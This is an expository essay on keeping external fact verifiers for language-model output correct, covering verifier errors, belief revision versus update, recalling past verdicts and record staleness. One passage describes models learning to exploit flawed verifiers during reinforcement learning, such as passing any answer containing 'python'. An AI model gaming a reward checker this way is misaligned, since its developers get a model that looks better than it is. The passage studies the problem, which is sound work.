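# Keeping external fact verifiers correct as the world changes

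## What an external fact verifier is and how it can be wrong

An external fact verifier is a system that checks a claim against a reference kept outside the model that made the claim, such as an encyclopaedia, a database or a collection of documents. It treats the reference as true and labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Developers build these systems because language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce fluent false statements even when given the right source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard for document summaries on which the newest models from four large developers had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent in October 2026.

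A verifier tests grounded factuality, which LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines as whether evidence documents support a statement. This is weaker than truth, because a document that fully supports a claim can itself be wrong.

Proof checkers such as Lean test whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, so a proof that passes today will pass in fifty years. A fact verifier's verdict, however, applies only as of a particular date. For example, the correct verdict on "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg" can change from "supported" on Monday to "refuted" on Tuesday if the recommended maximum changes.

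Some checks use no reference. Instead, a model judges a statement, its own or another's, from what it learned in training. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested this on 13,530 facts from three knowledge graphs, which are databases of subject–relation–object triples. They found the models too unstable for real use, and adding evidence from web searches helped only inconsistently. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 for leading models that relied on built-in knowledge, and names curated evidence as the key to doing better. So a reference helps if somebody maintains it. People can also inspect and correct its records, whereas a trained model has no separate records to edit.

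### From an answer to a verdict

In an invented medicines reference, record r1 is the regulator's label, which sets the daily maximum for drug D at 40 mg. Record r3 is a special licence that independently allows one clinic to prescribe 40 mg. Either record is enough to establish the conclusion c, "this clinic may prescribe 40 mg", and the clinic's stock plan depends on c. A chatbot writes to a doctor at the clinic, "Drug D treats migraine, and you may prescribe up to 40 mg a day."

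The verifier starts by splitting the answer into single claims. The sentence yields one claim about migraine and one about the dose. Each claim must make sense on its own, so "you" becomes "this clinic". Splitting can go wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes compound claims that were not split and then passed even though the evidence supported only part of them.

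The verifier then retrieves evidence. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of training models for factual accuracy, a search returns the five most relevant Wikipedia pages for each claim, and a ranking model picks the five most relevant passages from them. The system in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) searches a database first. It links each name in the claim to an identifier, fetches the triples that mention it, such as (Barack Obama, birthplace, Hawaii), and keeps the five closest to the claim. If these are not enough to decide the claim, as happened in about 23 per cent of test cases in one configuration, the system rewrites the claim as search queries and searches the web.

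A model then compares the claim with the retrieved material and gives a verdict. It labels the dose claim "supported". If the reference contains nothing on migraine, the other claim should get "not enough information". Some verifiers have only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", so a claim the reference doesn't cover gets the same label as one it contradicts. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopaedia articles written by a language model, keeps three verdicts for this reason.

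### What a wrong verdict does

When a verifier filters answers before people see them, any false claim it passes goes straight to the reader. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that was sent unchecked and credited an attorney with a court victory he had only written about. False alarms do slower damage, because they waste experts' time and people learn to ignore the verifier. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence against a claim only when two of its component models agree. On a sample, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest component did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

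Developers also use verdicts to score models. For OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, a grading model listed the factual claims in each answer to public test questions, checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. On real user prompts OpenAI used a similar grader, which agreed with human judgements of factuality 75 per cent of the time. Inspection showed that the grader had often caught errors the humans missed. Wrong verdicts distort the published scores, and the distortion can be large. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two verifiers over the same 2,000 claims, and one flagged 28.8 per cent as unsupported while the other flagged 11.0 per cent. Both ranked finance as the most error-prone subject, so comparisons may be reliable even when absolute rates are not. A stale reference would make even comparisons between models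 unreliable, because it marks down whichever model has the newer facts.

The most consequential use is probably training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever is rewarded, and a verifier can supply the reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two designs. In the first, the reward is the share of claims that are supported, R = s/n for s supported claims out of n, with extra terms for detail and relevance so that a few safe sentences do not get full marks. The second gives all or none of the reward, depending on whether the answer contradicts the retrieved documents. A gap in the reference lowers the reward for a true claim under the first design but not the second, while a wrong record does harm under both.

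The harm a verifier's errors cause depends on their pattern. Earlier studies flipped verdicts at random and concluded that errors mostly slow training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues built patterned errors into a checker for arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). When the checker rejected correct answers in one format, the model switched to another format and caught up. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer that contained the word "python", true performance fell to near zero.

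The arithmetic numbers should not be applied to medicine, but a wrong record does produce patterned errors, because the verifier passes the same false claim every time. False rejections may also be worse for facts than for arithmetic. A model can get a correct sum accepted by changing its format, but when a record contradicts a true claim, the model can avoid rejection only by omitting the claim or asserting the false one. A medical experiment points in the same direction, though the fault there was a weak verifier, not a wrong reference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained under a weak verifier reached its best score on an independent health test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under a stronger verifier, the score kept rising.

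### Sentences, worlds and what follows from a record

We need a few terms from logic to say when a verdict is right. A sentence is a statement that is either true or false, such as r1. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. For example, the regulator caps drug D at 40 mg in some worlds and at 20 mg in others. A set of sentences is consistent if all of them are true together in at least one possible world. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set if it is true in every world where the whole set is true. So c is a consequence of r3, and also of r1 together with the rule that a clinic may prescribe up to the label's maximum.

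The belief base is the finite set of sentences that the reference stores, here r1, r3 and the rule. The belief set contains everything that follows from them. It includes c, "this clinic may prescribe 30 mg", "the maximum is 40 mg or it is raining" and infinitely many other sentences, so no computer stores it as a list. Two different bases can generate the same belief set. For example, one reference might store c as a separate record and another might leave the verifier to derive it. Their belief sets would differ only when somebody withdrew r1 and r3.

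A verifier reads a consistent reference correctly if it returns "supported" when the claim belongs to the belief set, "refuted" when the claim's negation does, and "not enough information" when neither does. Any other verdict is a misreading. A verifier that reads the reference correctly can still be wrong about the world if the reference is wrong.

### Five ways for a reference to be at fault

Suppose that the verifier reads correctly and that the reference has a record on the point in question. Four combinations are then possible.

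| | Reference right on this point | Reference wrong on this point |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Supported, correctly | Refuted: a truth rejected |
| **False claim** | Refuted, correctly | Supported: a falsehood passed |

The bottom right cell needs a qualification, because a verifier with a wrong record passes only the false claims that agree with that record. If the true maximum is 20 mg and r1 gives 40 mg, the verifier passes the false claim "40 mg" but still refutes the false claim "60 mg", even though it is comparing that claim with a wrong value. A model may still make the errors that pass, because it may have learned from the same outdated pages that went into the reference.

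A reference can be faulty in five ways. It can be wrong from the start, as when a clerk types 40 where the regulator wrote 20. It can be stale, as when the regulator lowered the maximum last month but r1 still gives the old one. It can lack a record the verifier needs, since without r1 and r3 the verifier has no grounds for c. It can contradict itself, as when two labels give different maxima. It can also contain a forged label that somebody planted so that a dangerous dose passes. In terms of possible worlds, a wrong, stale or planted record rules out the actual world, a missing record leaves too many worlds open, and a contradiction rules out every world.

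Records are often wrong from the start, even when specialists write them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level experts to label claims from long AI-written research reports. Working unassisted, the experts were right on 60.8 per cent of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent after four rounds in which verifiers could challenge a label with evidence and an auditor ruled on the dispute.

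Results from the database of Kolli and colleagues indicate how much missing records matter. Used on its own, with a language model to read it, the database reached a precision of 0.944 but a recall of only 0.734. Its verdicts were reliable when it had relevant records, but it often had none. Stale and contradictory records are common enough to need separate treatment, and planted records involve an opponent who adapts.

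### Misreading a sound reference

A verifier that read its reference perfectly would still pass on every one of these faults. Verifiers can also misread the reference, which limits how much even a perfect one helps, and recent tests suggest that misreading is still common.

According to Hobbs and Hinson, by mid-November 2026 the best systems had reached about 79.5 per cent on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that supplies the evidence with each claim. The figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some of the shortfall comes from flaws in the benchmark. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and found 6.7 per cent mislabelled and 9.1 per cent ambiguous. Correcting the labels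 and dropping the ambiguous examples moved one specialised verifier from second place to fifth.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates errors in reading evidence from errors in searching for it. The study gave a small language model 293 claims and stores of evidence so small that a search could hardly miss. The system got 62 of the claims wrong even though the store held evidence for them, and in 56 of those cases the model had the complete evidence. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model retrieved the sentence that refutes this and concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A safety rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for quotations, was triggered by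 a claim about revenue that "goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb of speech.

Excessive caution accounts for much of this. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence, the models reached no decision on 8 to 38 per cent of the claims that had a definite answer, and larger models were not reliably better. The researchers did not confirm that the evidence was complete in that part of the study. *Peerify* (2026), a test on claims from peer reviews, attributes 55.3 per cent of the errors on one set to verifiers that had the right passage but held back because some fine detail did not appear word for word. Whether this counts as misreading depends on the standard of proof. Under strict logic, a verifier is right not to conclude that a film isn't horror from a record that calls it science fiction, but the human annotators accepted that inference.

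The answer "not enough evidence" is also often correct. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared general language models with a smaller model trained to detect whether one text implies another. Given the same five sentences, the two kinds of verifier gave the same verdict on only 31 to 38 per cent of scientific claims. In most of the disagreements, the language model answered "not enough evidence" while the smaller model gave a definite verdict. The language model was right in about three quarters of all disagreements.

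A verifier can also make the opposite error and accept a plausible claim as supported when the source does not address it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 synthetic claims about them. The best model was 97 per cent accurate, but across all seven, the models accepted 15.4 per cent of the claims that the decision did not address, compared with 4.3 per cent of those it contradicted. One of the hardest claims described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites only the statute's number, and most of the models supplied its meaning from their training.

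In that case, what the models had learned was accurate, but it can also be wrong. If the regulator lowers the maximum for drug D to 20 mg and somebody corrects r1, a verifier whose training data are full of "40 mg" could still pass the old dose even though its reference is correct.

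## Correcting an error versus recording a change in the world

Suppose a report gives the daily maximum for drug D as 20 mg, but r1 gives 40 mg. Either r1 was wrong from the start or it has become outdated. The corrected record reads "20 mg" either way, but the two cases differ in what else the reference should contain afterwards and in which of the verifier's earlier verdicts somebody has to retract. Logicians call correcting an error "revision" and recording a change in the world "update", and they have a separate theory for each.

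### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory of revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Two of them came to the subject by studying how legal codes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the theory in symbols, where K is a belief set, φ and ψ are sentences, ¬φ means "not φ", and Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from the sentences in A.

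Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing: K+φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}). If φ contradicts K, the result is inconsistent, and a verifier could then find support for any claim, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. Contraction (K÷φ) removes φ and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision (K∗φ) adds φ and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

Contraction is the difficult operation, because logic alone does not settle what to remove. The clinic's base contains r1, r3 and the rule about the label's maximum. To remove c, "this clinic may prescribe 40 mg", the maintainers must drop r3, which implies c by itself, and either r1 or the rule. This leaves two largest subsets that do not imply c, {r1} and {the rule}. In partial meet contraction, the AGM method, the maintainers select the best of these subsets and keep what the selected ones have in common. If they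 select only {the rule}, they lose r1. If they cannot choose and select both, they lose everything, because the two subsets have nothing in common. Gärdenfors proposed ranking sentences by their value to inquiry and giving up the lowest first, which would usually favour a general rule over a single fact.

Revision then needs no separate machinery. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds it from the other two operations:

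K∗φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ

The maintainers first remove the negation of the new information and then add the information. To revise by "the maximum is 20 mg", they contract by "the maximum is not 20 mg" and then add the new figure. Because a drug has only one maximum, the contraction removes r1. A revision operation obeys six basic postulates if and only if it can be built in this way from a partial meet contraction.

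| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | φ ∈ K∗φ | The result contains the news. |
| Inclusion | K∗φ ⊆ K+φ | Nothing enters except what follows from the old beliefs and the news together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K∗φ = K+φ | If the news contradicts nothing, add it and drop nothing. |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K∗φ | Consistent news never produces a contradiction. |
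| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K∗φ = K∗ψ | The wording of the news makes no difference. |

Success is the most controversial of the six, and some variants of the theory drop it because accepting every report means accepting forged ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the postulates also permit an operation that responds to any conflict by discarding all of K and keeping only the news and its consequences. A maintainer correcting the dose of drug D could delete every record about other drugs and still comply. To prevent this, some logicians have added conditions that confine a change to related sentences.

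### Changing each possible world separately

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates fits every kind of change. Their example of an update is the database instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%". The old salary was correct before the raise, and the new one does not contradict it.

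An incomplete reference leaves several possible worlds open. If the world has changed, the actual one has turned into something else, but the maintainers do not know which of the open worlds was actual. So they have to ask of each one what it would have become. Katsuno and Mendelzon give every world w its own ordering, ≤w, which ranks other worlds by how plausibly w could have changed into them. World w always comes first in its own ordering, so if the news is already true in w, nothing happens there. Write [K] for the set of worlds that K leaves open and [φ] for the worlds where φ is true. The update K⋄φ then leaves open the worlds

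[K⋄φ] = the union, over every w in [K], of the ≤w-first worlds in [φ].

Revision uses a single ordering of worlds, centred on K as a whole, and keeps the φ-worlds that come first. An open world where φ is false can therefore drop out of a revision without contributing any world to the result, whereas in an update every open world contributes at least one successor.

Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* gives the example of Fred, an employee who earns $40,000 at job level N in either Purchasing or Finance. News arrives that he now earns $50,000. If he is in Purchasing, it is more likely that he got a raise of that size without a promotion, so the update keeps him at level N. If he is in Finance, such a raise normally comes with a promotion, so the update moves him to level N+1. The database then contains "if Fred is in Finance, he is at level N+1", although it still does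 not contain his department.

*Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) lists nine postulates for updating belief sets. Most match AGM postulates, but two differ in ways that matter here. A weaker rule replaces vacuity: if φ is already in K, then K⋄φ = K. Another rule works world by world, requiring the update of K to contain exactly the sentences shared by the updates of all the worlds K leaves open. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, notes that revising an inconsistent belief set by consistent news makes it consistent, while updating it leaves it inconsistent. A contradictory reference leaves no worlds open, so an update has nothing to change and cannot repair the contradiction.

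### Drugs D and E

On 1 March, a reference records that exactly one of two drugs, D and E, is licensed, but not which one. On 10 March, a report arrives that D is licensed. A chatbot then claims that E is not licensed, and the verifier has to check this claim.

Suppose first that a clerk has found D's licence, issued in February and still valid. Nothing has changed since 1 March, so this is a revision. Vacuity applies because K does not contain "D is not licensed", so the maintainers keep "exactly one is licensed" and add "D is licensed". Together these imply that E is not licensed, so the verdict is "supported".

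Suppose instead that a new law took effect on 9 March and licensed every drug in D's chemical class, which does not include E. This is an update, and the maintainers have to consider the two open worlds separately. In the world where D already had the licence, the law makes no difference. In the world where E had it, D gains a licence and E keeps its own.

| Possible world | Open on 1 March | Open after revision | Open after update |
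|---|---|---|---|
| D licensed, E not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E licensed, D not | Yes | No | No |
| Both licensed | No | No | Yes |
| Neither licensed | No | No | No |

After the update, D is licensed in every open world but E is licensed in only some, so the verdict on "E is not licensed" is "not enough information". The update also removes "exactly one is licensed" from the belief set even though the news did not contradict it, which vacuity would forbid. A maintainer who only appends "D is licensed" to the stored records gets the answer for revision by default, and the verifier will then accept "E is not licensed", which may be false.

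The result of the update depends on the orderings. If the regulator never licenses both drugs at once, E loses its licence when D gains one, so the second world changes into the first and E is not licensed. "Exactly one" is then a standing law of the domain, whereas above it described a temporary state, and the wording of a record seldom shows which is meant. Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared the proposed update operations partly on how they handle such laws. They found only two of the operations satisfactory and rejected two of the Katsuno–Mendelzon postulates outright. The idea of changing each world separately has more support than any particular list of rules for doing it.

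### Which past verdicts to recall

The distinction also determines what to do about verdicts the verifier has already given. In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues built a logic in which an agent keeps a history of its actions and can reason about what it used to believe. When the agent goes from believing φ to believing ¬φ, it concludes that it was right to believe φ before if an action changed the world, and that it was mistaken if it merely sensed something. The proof of the second result requires that the sensing did not itself change φ. In one of their examples, the agent thinks it is in room 1, checks a sensor, and learns that it is in room 2 and that its earlier belief was false.

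The same reasoning applies to a verifier's log. Suppose the maintainers entered r1 on 1 March and received the report of 20 mg on 10 November. Between those dates, the verifier twice returned "supported" for the claim that the daily maximum is 40 mg.

| Date of the verdict | If a clerk mistyped 20 as 40 | If the regulator lowered the limit on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Wrong, recall | Right for its date |
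| 5 November | Wrong, recall | Wrong, recall |

After a revision, every verdict that relied on the record's false value was wrong. After an update, only verdicts from before the change took effect remain correct for their date. The verdict of 5 November came after the change but before the maintainers learned of it. The same recall rule covers both columns. It applies to every verdict that relied on the old value and that the verifier gave on or after the date from which the new value held. In a revision that date is no later than the record itself, so the recall covers every verdict that relied on the old value. It should include "refuted" verdicts on claims of 20 mg as well as "supported" ones on claims of 40 mg. A conclusion can survive if it has independent support, as c does from r3.

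Confusing an error with a change in the world causes problems either way. If maintainers treat a lowered limit as a typing error, they withdraw correct verdicts, and the verifier starts to reject the true claim that the maximum was 40 mg in June. If they treat a typing error as a lowered limit, nobody contacts the doctors who were given the wrong limit in June. For medicines, the second mistake is clearly worse. It also affects published scores and model training. Developers can recompute a score from the corrected reference, but a model that has already learned from wrong rewards needs more training.

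### Reports that give no effective date

Many reports omit the date their claims became true. A leaflet that reads "maximum daily dose 20 mg" could reflect either a corrected error or a change in the limit. Likewise, "D is licensed" could come from the clerk or from the new law.

When news contradicts nothing in the reference, treating it as an update is the safe default. Bonanno proves that an update never yields more than an expansion would (K⋄φ ⊆ K+φ). When φ is consistent with K, revision and expansion are the same by vacuity, so K⋄φ ⊆ K∗φ. The verifier therefore supports nothing after an update that it would not also support after a revision, though it may support less. If it treats the undated report about D as an update, it loses only its definite verdict on E.

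Contradictory news has no such default. The leaflet replaces 40 mg with 20 mg whether it corrects an error or reports a change, so the current verdict on the dose is clear, but whether each earlier verdict was correct depends on the missing date. It is safest to treat all verdicts that relied on r1 as suspect until somebody finds out whether and when the limit changed.

Another approach is to put dates in the sentences. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed storing pairs such as ⟨φ, t⟩, meaning that φ holds at time t. The reference then contains ⟨exactly one of D and E is licensed, 1 March⟩. Adding ⟨D is licensed, 1 March⟩ implies that E was not licensed on 1 March, while adding ⟨D is licensed, 10 March⟩ instead implies nothing about E on either date. Both results are correct, and the maintainers use only expansion to get them.

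Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision can handle a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence does not vary with time. If "at time 0 the block is on the table" is true, it stays true after the block is moved. They took a system that performs Katsuno–Mendelzon update and replaced each sentence p with a family of sentences, "p is true at time m". The new system came very close to AGM revision. It differed only because AGM requires a ranking in which any two possibilities can be compared, and some variants of revision have already relaxed that requirement. On this view, much of the difference between revision and update comes from the language used to state facts. Maintainers who date their records don't have to choose between the two operations, but they still have to find out which date each new fact applies to.

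### When the Riemann hypothesis stopped being open

Even in mathematics, where truths do not change, an update to a verifier can record a change in the world rather than correct an error. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, is an example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of it as a 17-million-line library for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct, after dozens of people had compiled the library and several independent checkers had accepted it.

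A reference that stored the sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is open" had a true record for more than a century and a half, until a proof appeared in November. "Open" describes what mathematicians have proved, which changed even though no mathematical truth did. The record therefore needs updating, but a verdict of "supported" from 1 November stands. The sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is true", by contrast, was true all along, but the reference had no record either way. The proof adds a record without displacing any, which makes this an expansion, the simplest case of revision. An earlier verdict of "not enough information" was a correct reading of an incomplete reference. But if the verifier had refuted the claim because nobody had proved it, that verdict was always a mistake and needs recalling.

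One piece of news thus requires a correction to one sentence and an update to another, even though the two appear side by side in any encyclopaedia article. The choice between them depends on the sentence, not its subject. The update also needs an effective date, which is unclear because the word "open" is vague. The record became false on 20 November if "open" means that nobody has published a proof, or on 21 November if it means that nobody has checked one. A day hardly matters in this case, but the gap between publishing a proof and checking it can be much longer.

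### How different the two operations really are

The most direct objection to this distinction is that revision and update are nearly the same operation. Peppas and others argued in 1996 that, for a fixed belief set K, "revising K is much the same as updating K", and Bonanno reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Six of the eight axioms for full AGM revision also hold for update, and the other two are stronger versions of axioms for one kind of update.

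In an example from Bonanno, an agent outside two rooms believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. If a camera shows that the light in room B is on, the agent should conclude that the light in room A is on too. If the agent instead watches a robot enter room B and trigger a motion switch, it should conclude nothing about room A. Bonanno's models of the two cases have the same states and initial beliefs, and differ in only one link. From the state with both lights off, the nearest state with light B on is "both on" in the first model and "only B on" in the second.

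The formal result is sound, but it doesn't show that maintainers can ignore the distinction. To make an update on drugs D and E give the same answer as a revision, they would have to stipulate that the world where only E is licensed most plausibly changes into the world where only D is. This means assuming that E loses its licence when D gains one, which is a factual claim about the regulator and is false in the example. The stipulation would also cause trouble later, because the equivalence holds for one fixed belief set K and a working reference goes through thousands. The world-by-world rule applies the same orderings to every belief set, so if a reference listed E as licensed and D as unlicensed, updating it to show that D is now licensed would also remove E's licence.

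Bonanno also concludes that, in these models, ψ belongs to the changed belief set exactly when the agent already believed "if φ, then ψ". This seems to me harder to set aside than the first conclusion.

That condition fits supposing φ better than it fits being told φ, and Bonanno thinks it calls into question the usual reading of both theories as accounts of how beliefs respond to new information.

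### What update takes for granted

Friedman and Halpern give a reason for the same doubt. Both theories assume that an observation of φ carries no information beyond φ, but real observations usually do. Someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston also learns that cable television has reached Nepal.

Such extra information also matters in the example of drugs D and E. Suppose the report of 10 March reads "the regulator granted D its first licence yesterday". Then D had no licence on 1 March, so E must have had one, and unless something else happened E still has it. The right verdict on "E is not licensed" is now "refuted". The sentence "D is licensed" can therefore lead to any of the three verdicts, depending on how it became true and how the maintainers learned it. They can still reach the right verdict by first revising by "D was not licensed on 1 March", which leaves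 one possible world, and then updating that world by "D is licensed". But they can only do this if they keep the whole report, not just its headline.

Friedman and Halpern also show that update always attributes a surprise to a recent change, because it assumes that abnormal events happen as late as possible. This assumption is wrong for a reference whose maintainers learn of changes late. If the regulator lowered the limit in June and the maintainers learn of it in November, an update that dates the change to November leaves five months of wrong verdicts uncorrected. The problem does not arise if the report of the change states its effective date.

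Irreversible changes cause a different difficulty, because Katsuno–Mendelzon update requires every world considered possible to have a successor in which the news is true, even if that world could not change that way. Aravanis and Koutras describe a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it, when the cup may be broken. Standard update can produce a world where the broken cup is full. One existing variant deletes the broken-cup world, and another leaves the cup where it was. Their own version first reduces the news in each world to the part that could have come true there, so the broken cup ends up on the table and empty. For a reference, somebody therefore has to specify which changes are possible.

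Boutilier argues that hardly anybody could order whole worlds by how plausibly one turns into another, but people who know a domain can list its events, with their effects and rough likelihoods. Boutilier therefore rebuilds update so that it first finds the most plausible event that would explain the news, then works out what else that event would have changed. In Fred's case the events are a raise and a promotion. For medicines they might be a new licence, a withdrawal and a lowered limit. This version seems more workable for maintainers, since regulators already publish notices of such events.

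### The dispute over recovery

Contraction has six basic postulates of its own. Closure and extensionality carry over from revision. Success now requires that φ be gone, unless it is a logical truth, inclusion that nothing new enter, and vacuity that removing an absent sentence change nothing. The sixth, recovery, is the most debated postulate in the field:

K ⊆ (K÷φ)+φ

If the maintainers remove a sentence and then put it back, they must regain everything they had before. This requirement is meant to prevent needless losses, and it seems right in simple cases. For example, someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, returns to her earlier beliefs.

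The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where the recovery postulate fails. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had a son, a daughter, or any child at all. Later, a reliable source confirms that she did have a child. Under recovery, accepting this also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, even though the novel is still the only source for them.

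The fault comes from logical closure. For recovery to hold, K÷φ must keep the sentence "if φ, then ψ" for every ψ in K. The original belief set contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" only because it contained "she had a son", and in classical logic any conditional with a true second half is true. A belief base avoids the problem because it doesn't store that conditional. The base holds "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", the contraction removes both, and adding "she had a child" brings back neither. Suppose a verifier's maintainers withdraw a discredited list of the conditions that drug D treats, and the regulator later confirms that D treats something. Under recovery, the verifier would again support every entry on the list.

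Logicians have tried to keep belief sets and drop recovery, with little success. Under the leading attempt, severe withdrawal, at least one of any two beliefs cannot be given up without losing the other. If a scholar could give up her belief about where she parked and still keep her belief about who wrote *The Tempest*, then giving up her belief about *The Tempest* would make her lose the one about where she parked. Finding a plausible alternative is still an open problem.

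The dispute over recovery matters little for revision. Under the Levi identity, maintainers revise by φ by first contracting by ¬φ and then adding φ. The doubtful sentences that recovery preserves in that contraction have the form "if ¬φ, then ψ". φ entails all of these, so they add nothing once φ is in the belief set. Recovery therefore matters when maintainers withdraw a record and later restore part of it, not when they replace one value with another.

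With bases, the result of a change depends on how someone wrote the records. One base might store "D is licensed" and "E is licensed". Another might store "D is licensed" and "E is licensed exactly when D is". Both generate the same belief set and so the same verdicts. But if the maintainers learn that D was never licensed, the first base still supports "E is licensed" and the second refutes it. This difference is useful if the second form reflects a real dependence between the two licences, but it can cause errors if that form was only a convenient way to write them.

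### The cost of exact revision

A last objection is that nobody can carry out these operations exactly on a large reference. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of half a century of work on the subject, Almeida and Casals (2026) report that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Listing the possible worlds is impractical because, while two yes-or-no sentences give the four worlds in the table above, 300 independent ones give about 10^90. Practical systems therefore approximate, and Almeida and Casals warn that approximations may lose the guarantees that made the theory attractive.

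The worst case assumes that sentences can be logically connected in arbitrary ways, but much of what a reference stores is simpler. If each record gives one value for one property of one drug, a new maximum for drug D can conflict directly only with the old maximum for drug D, which a lookup can find. The difficulty returns with general rules and with records like "exactly one of D and E is licensed", because they connect separate entries. Free text contains many such connections, and nobody has translated most of it into logic.

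Revision also needs a ranking of which sentences to give up first, and this may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Almeida and Casals find that the theory offers little guidance on how to get such a ranking from users, data or experts.

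## Records that were once true and no longer are

Even if every record in a reference is right when entered, some will be wrong a year later because the world has changed. To say exactly when a record went out of date, we need two dates. Valid time is the period during which a fact holds in the world. Recording time (transaction time to database researchers) is when somebody entered the fact. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, include both in every fact. For example, (Ronaldo, residence, Turin, 2018, 2018) means that the footballer moved to Turin in 2018 and the move was recorded that year.

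A record is stale if it was true when it was recorded and is no longer true. If the regulator lowers the maximum for drug D on 1 November, r1 is stale from that day, whether or not the maintainers know about the change. A mistyped record is not stale, because it was never true, and a missing record cannot be stale. If a clerk copies "40 mg" from an old leaflet on 5 November, the error is easy to mistake for staleness because the figure was once true, but it was already false when the clerk recorded it. Refreshing the reference more often from the same leaflet would not help.

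*ChurnBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that rely on stored copies of data, applies the same rule to answers. It counts an answer as a freshness error only if it is wrong now but was right when the facts behind it were last fresh. A wrong answer that matches some other past state of the world does not count, because the age of the data cannot explain it.

It is hard to tell from an edit history why a record changed. Wikidata, the open database that volunteers and bots maintain alongside Wikipedia, receives between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute, according to *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026). Some of these edits follow events, some correct errors and some are vandalism. Shrinivasan and Razniewski looked up the reasons for 200 changes made in 2020 to Wikidata's records on Premier League footballers. Only 9 per cent reflected a change in the world, while 62 per cent filled in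 something that had been true for some time and 29 per cent were corrections. These figures cover only edits, so they leave out stale records that nobody has touched. But they do show that a fact's being recorded recently is a poor guide to when it was true. Dates for when facts were true are also scarce. Nearly all the players had at least one dated record of a team, but only 3.9 per cent had one for the number of matches played, the next best-dated property.

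### The average stale share

Suppose that each record changes an average of λ times a year, and that the maintainers refresh the whole reference every T years. Suppose also that a change is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. This is called a Poisson process, and *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) describes it as the usual assumption in research on web crawling, where search engines' copies of web pages also go out of date.

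The chance that a record has not changed t years after a refresh is e^(−λt), so the chance that it is stale is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this from one refresh to the next gives the stale share:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

If a record changes once every four years on average, λ is 0.25. With a refresh every six months, λT is 0.125 and the average stale share is about 6 per cent. The share rises from zero just after a refresh to nearly 12 per cent just before the next one. When λT is small, the average is close to λT/2, because records that change between two refreshes do so about halfway through on average. Refreshing twice as often therefore roughly halves the stale share. A yearly refresh would leave 11.5 per cent of records stale on average, and a monthly one about 1 per cent.

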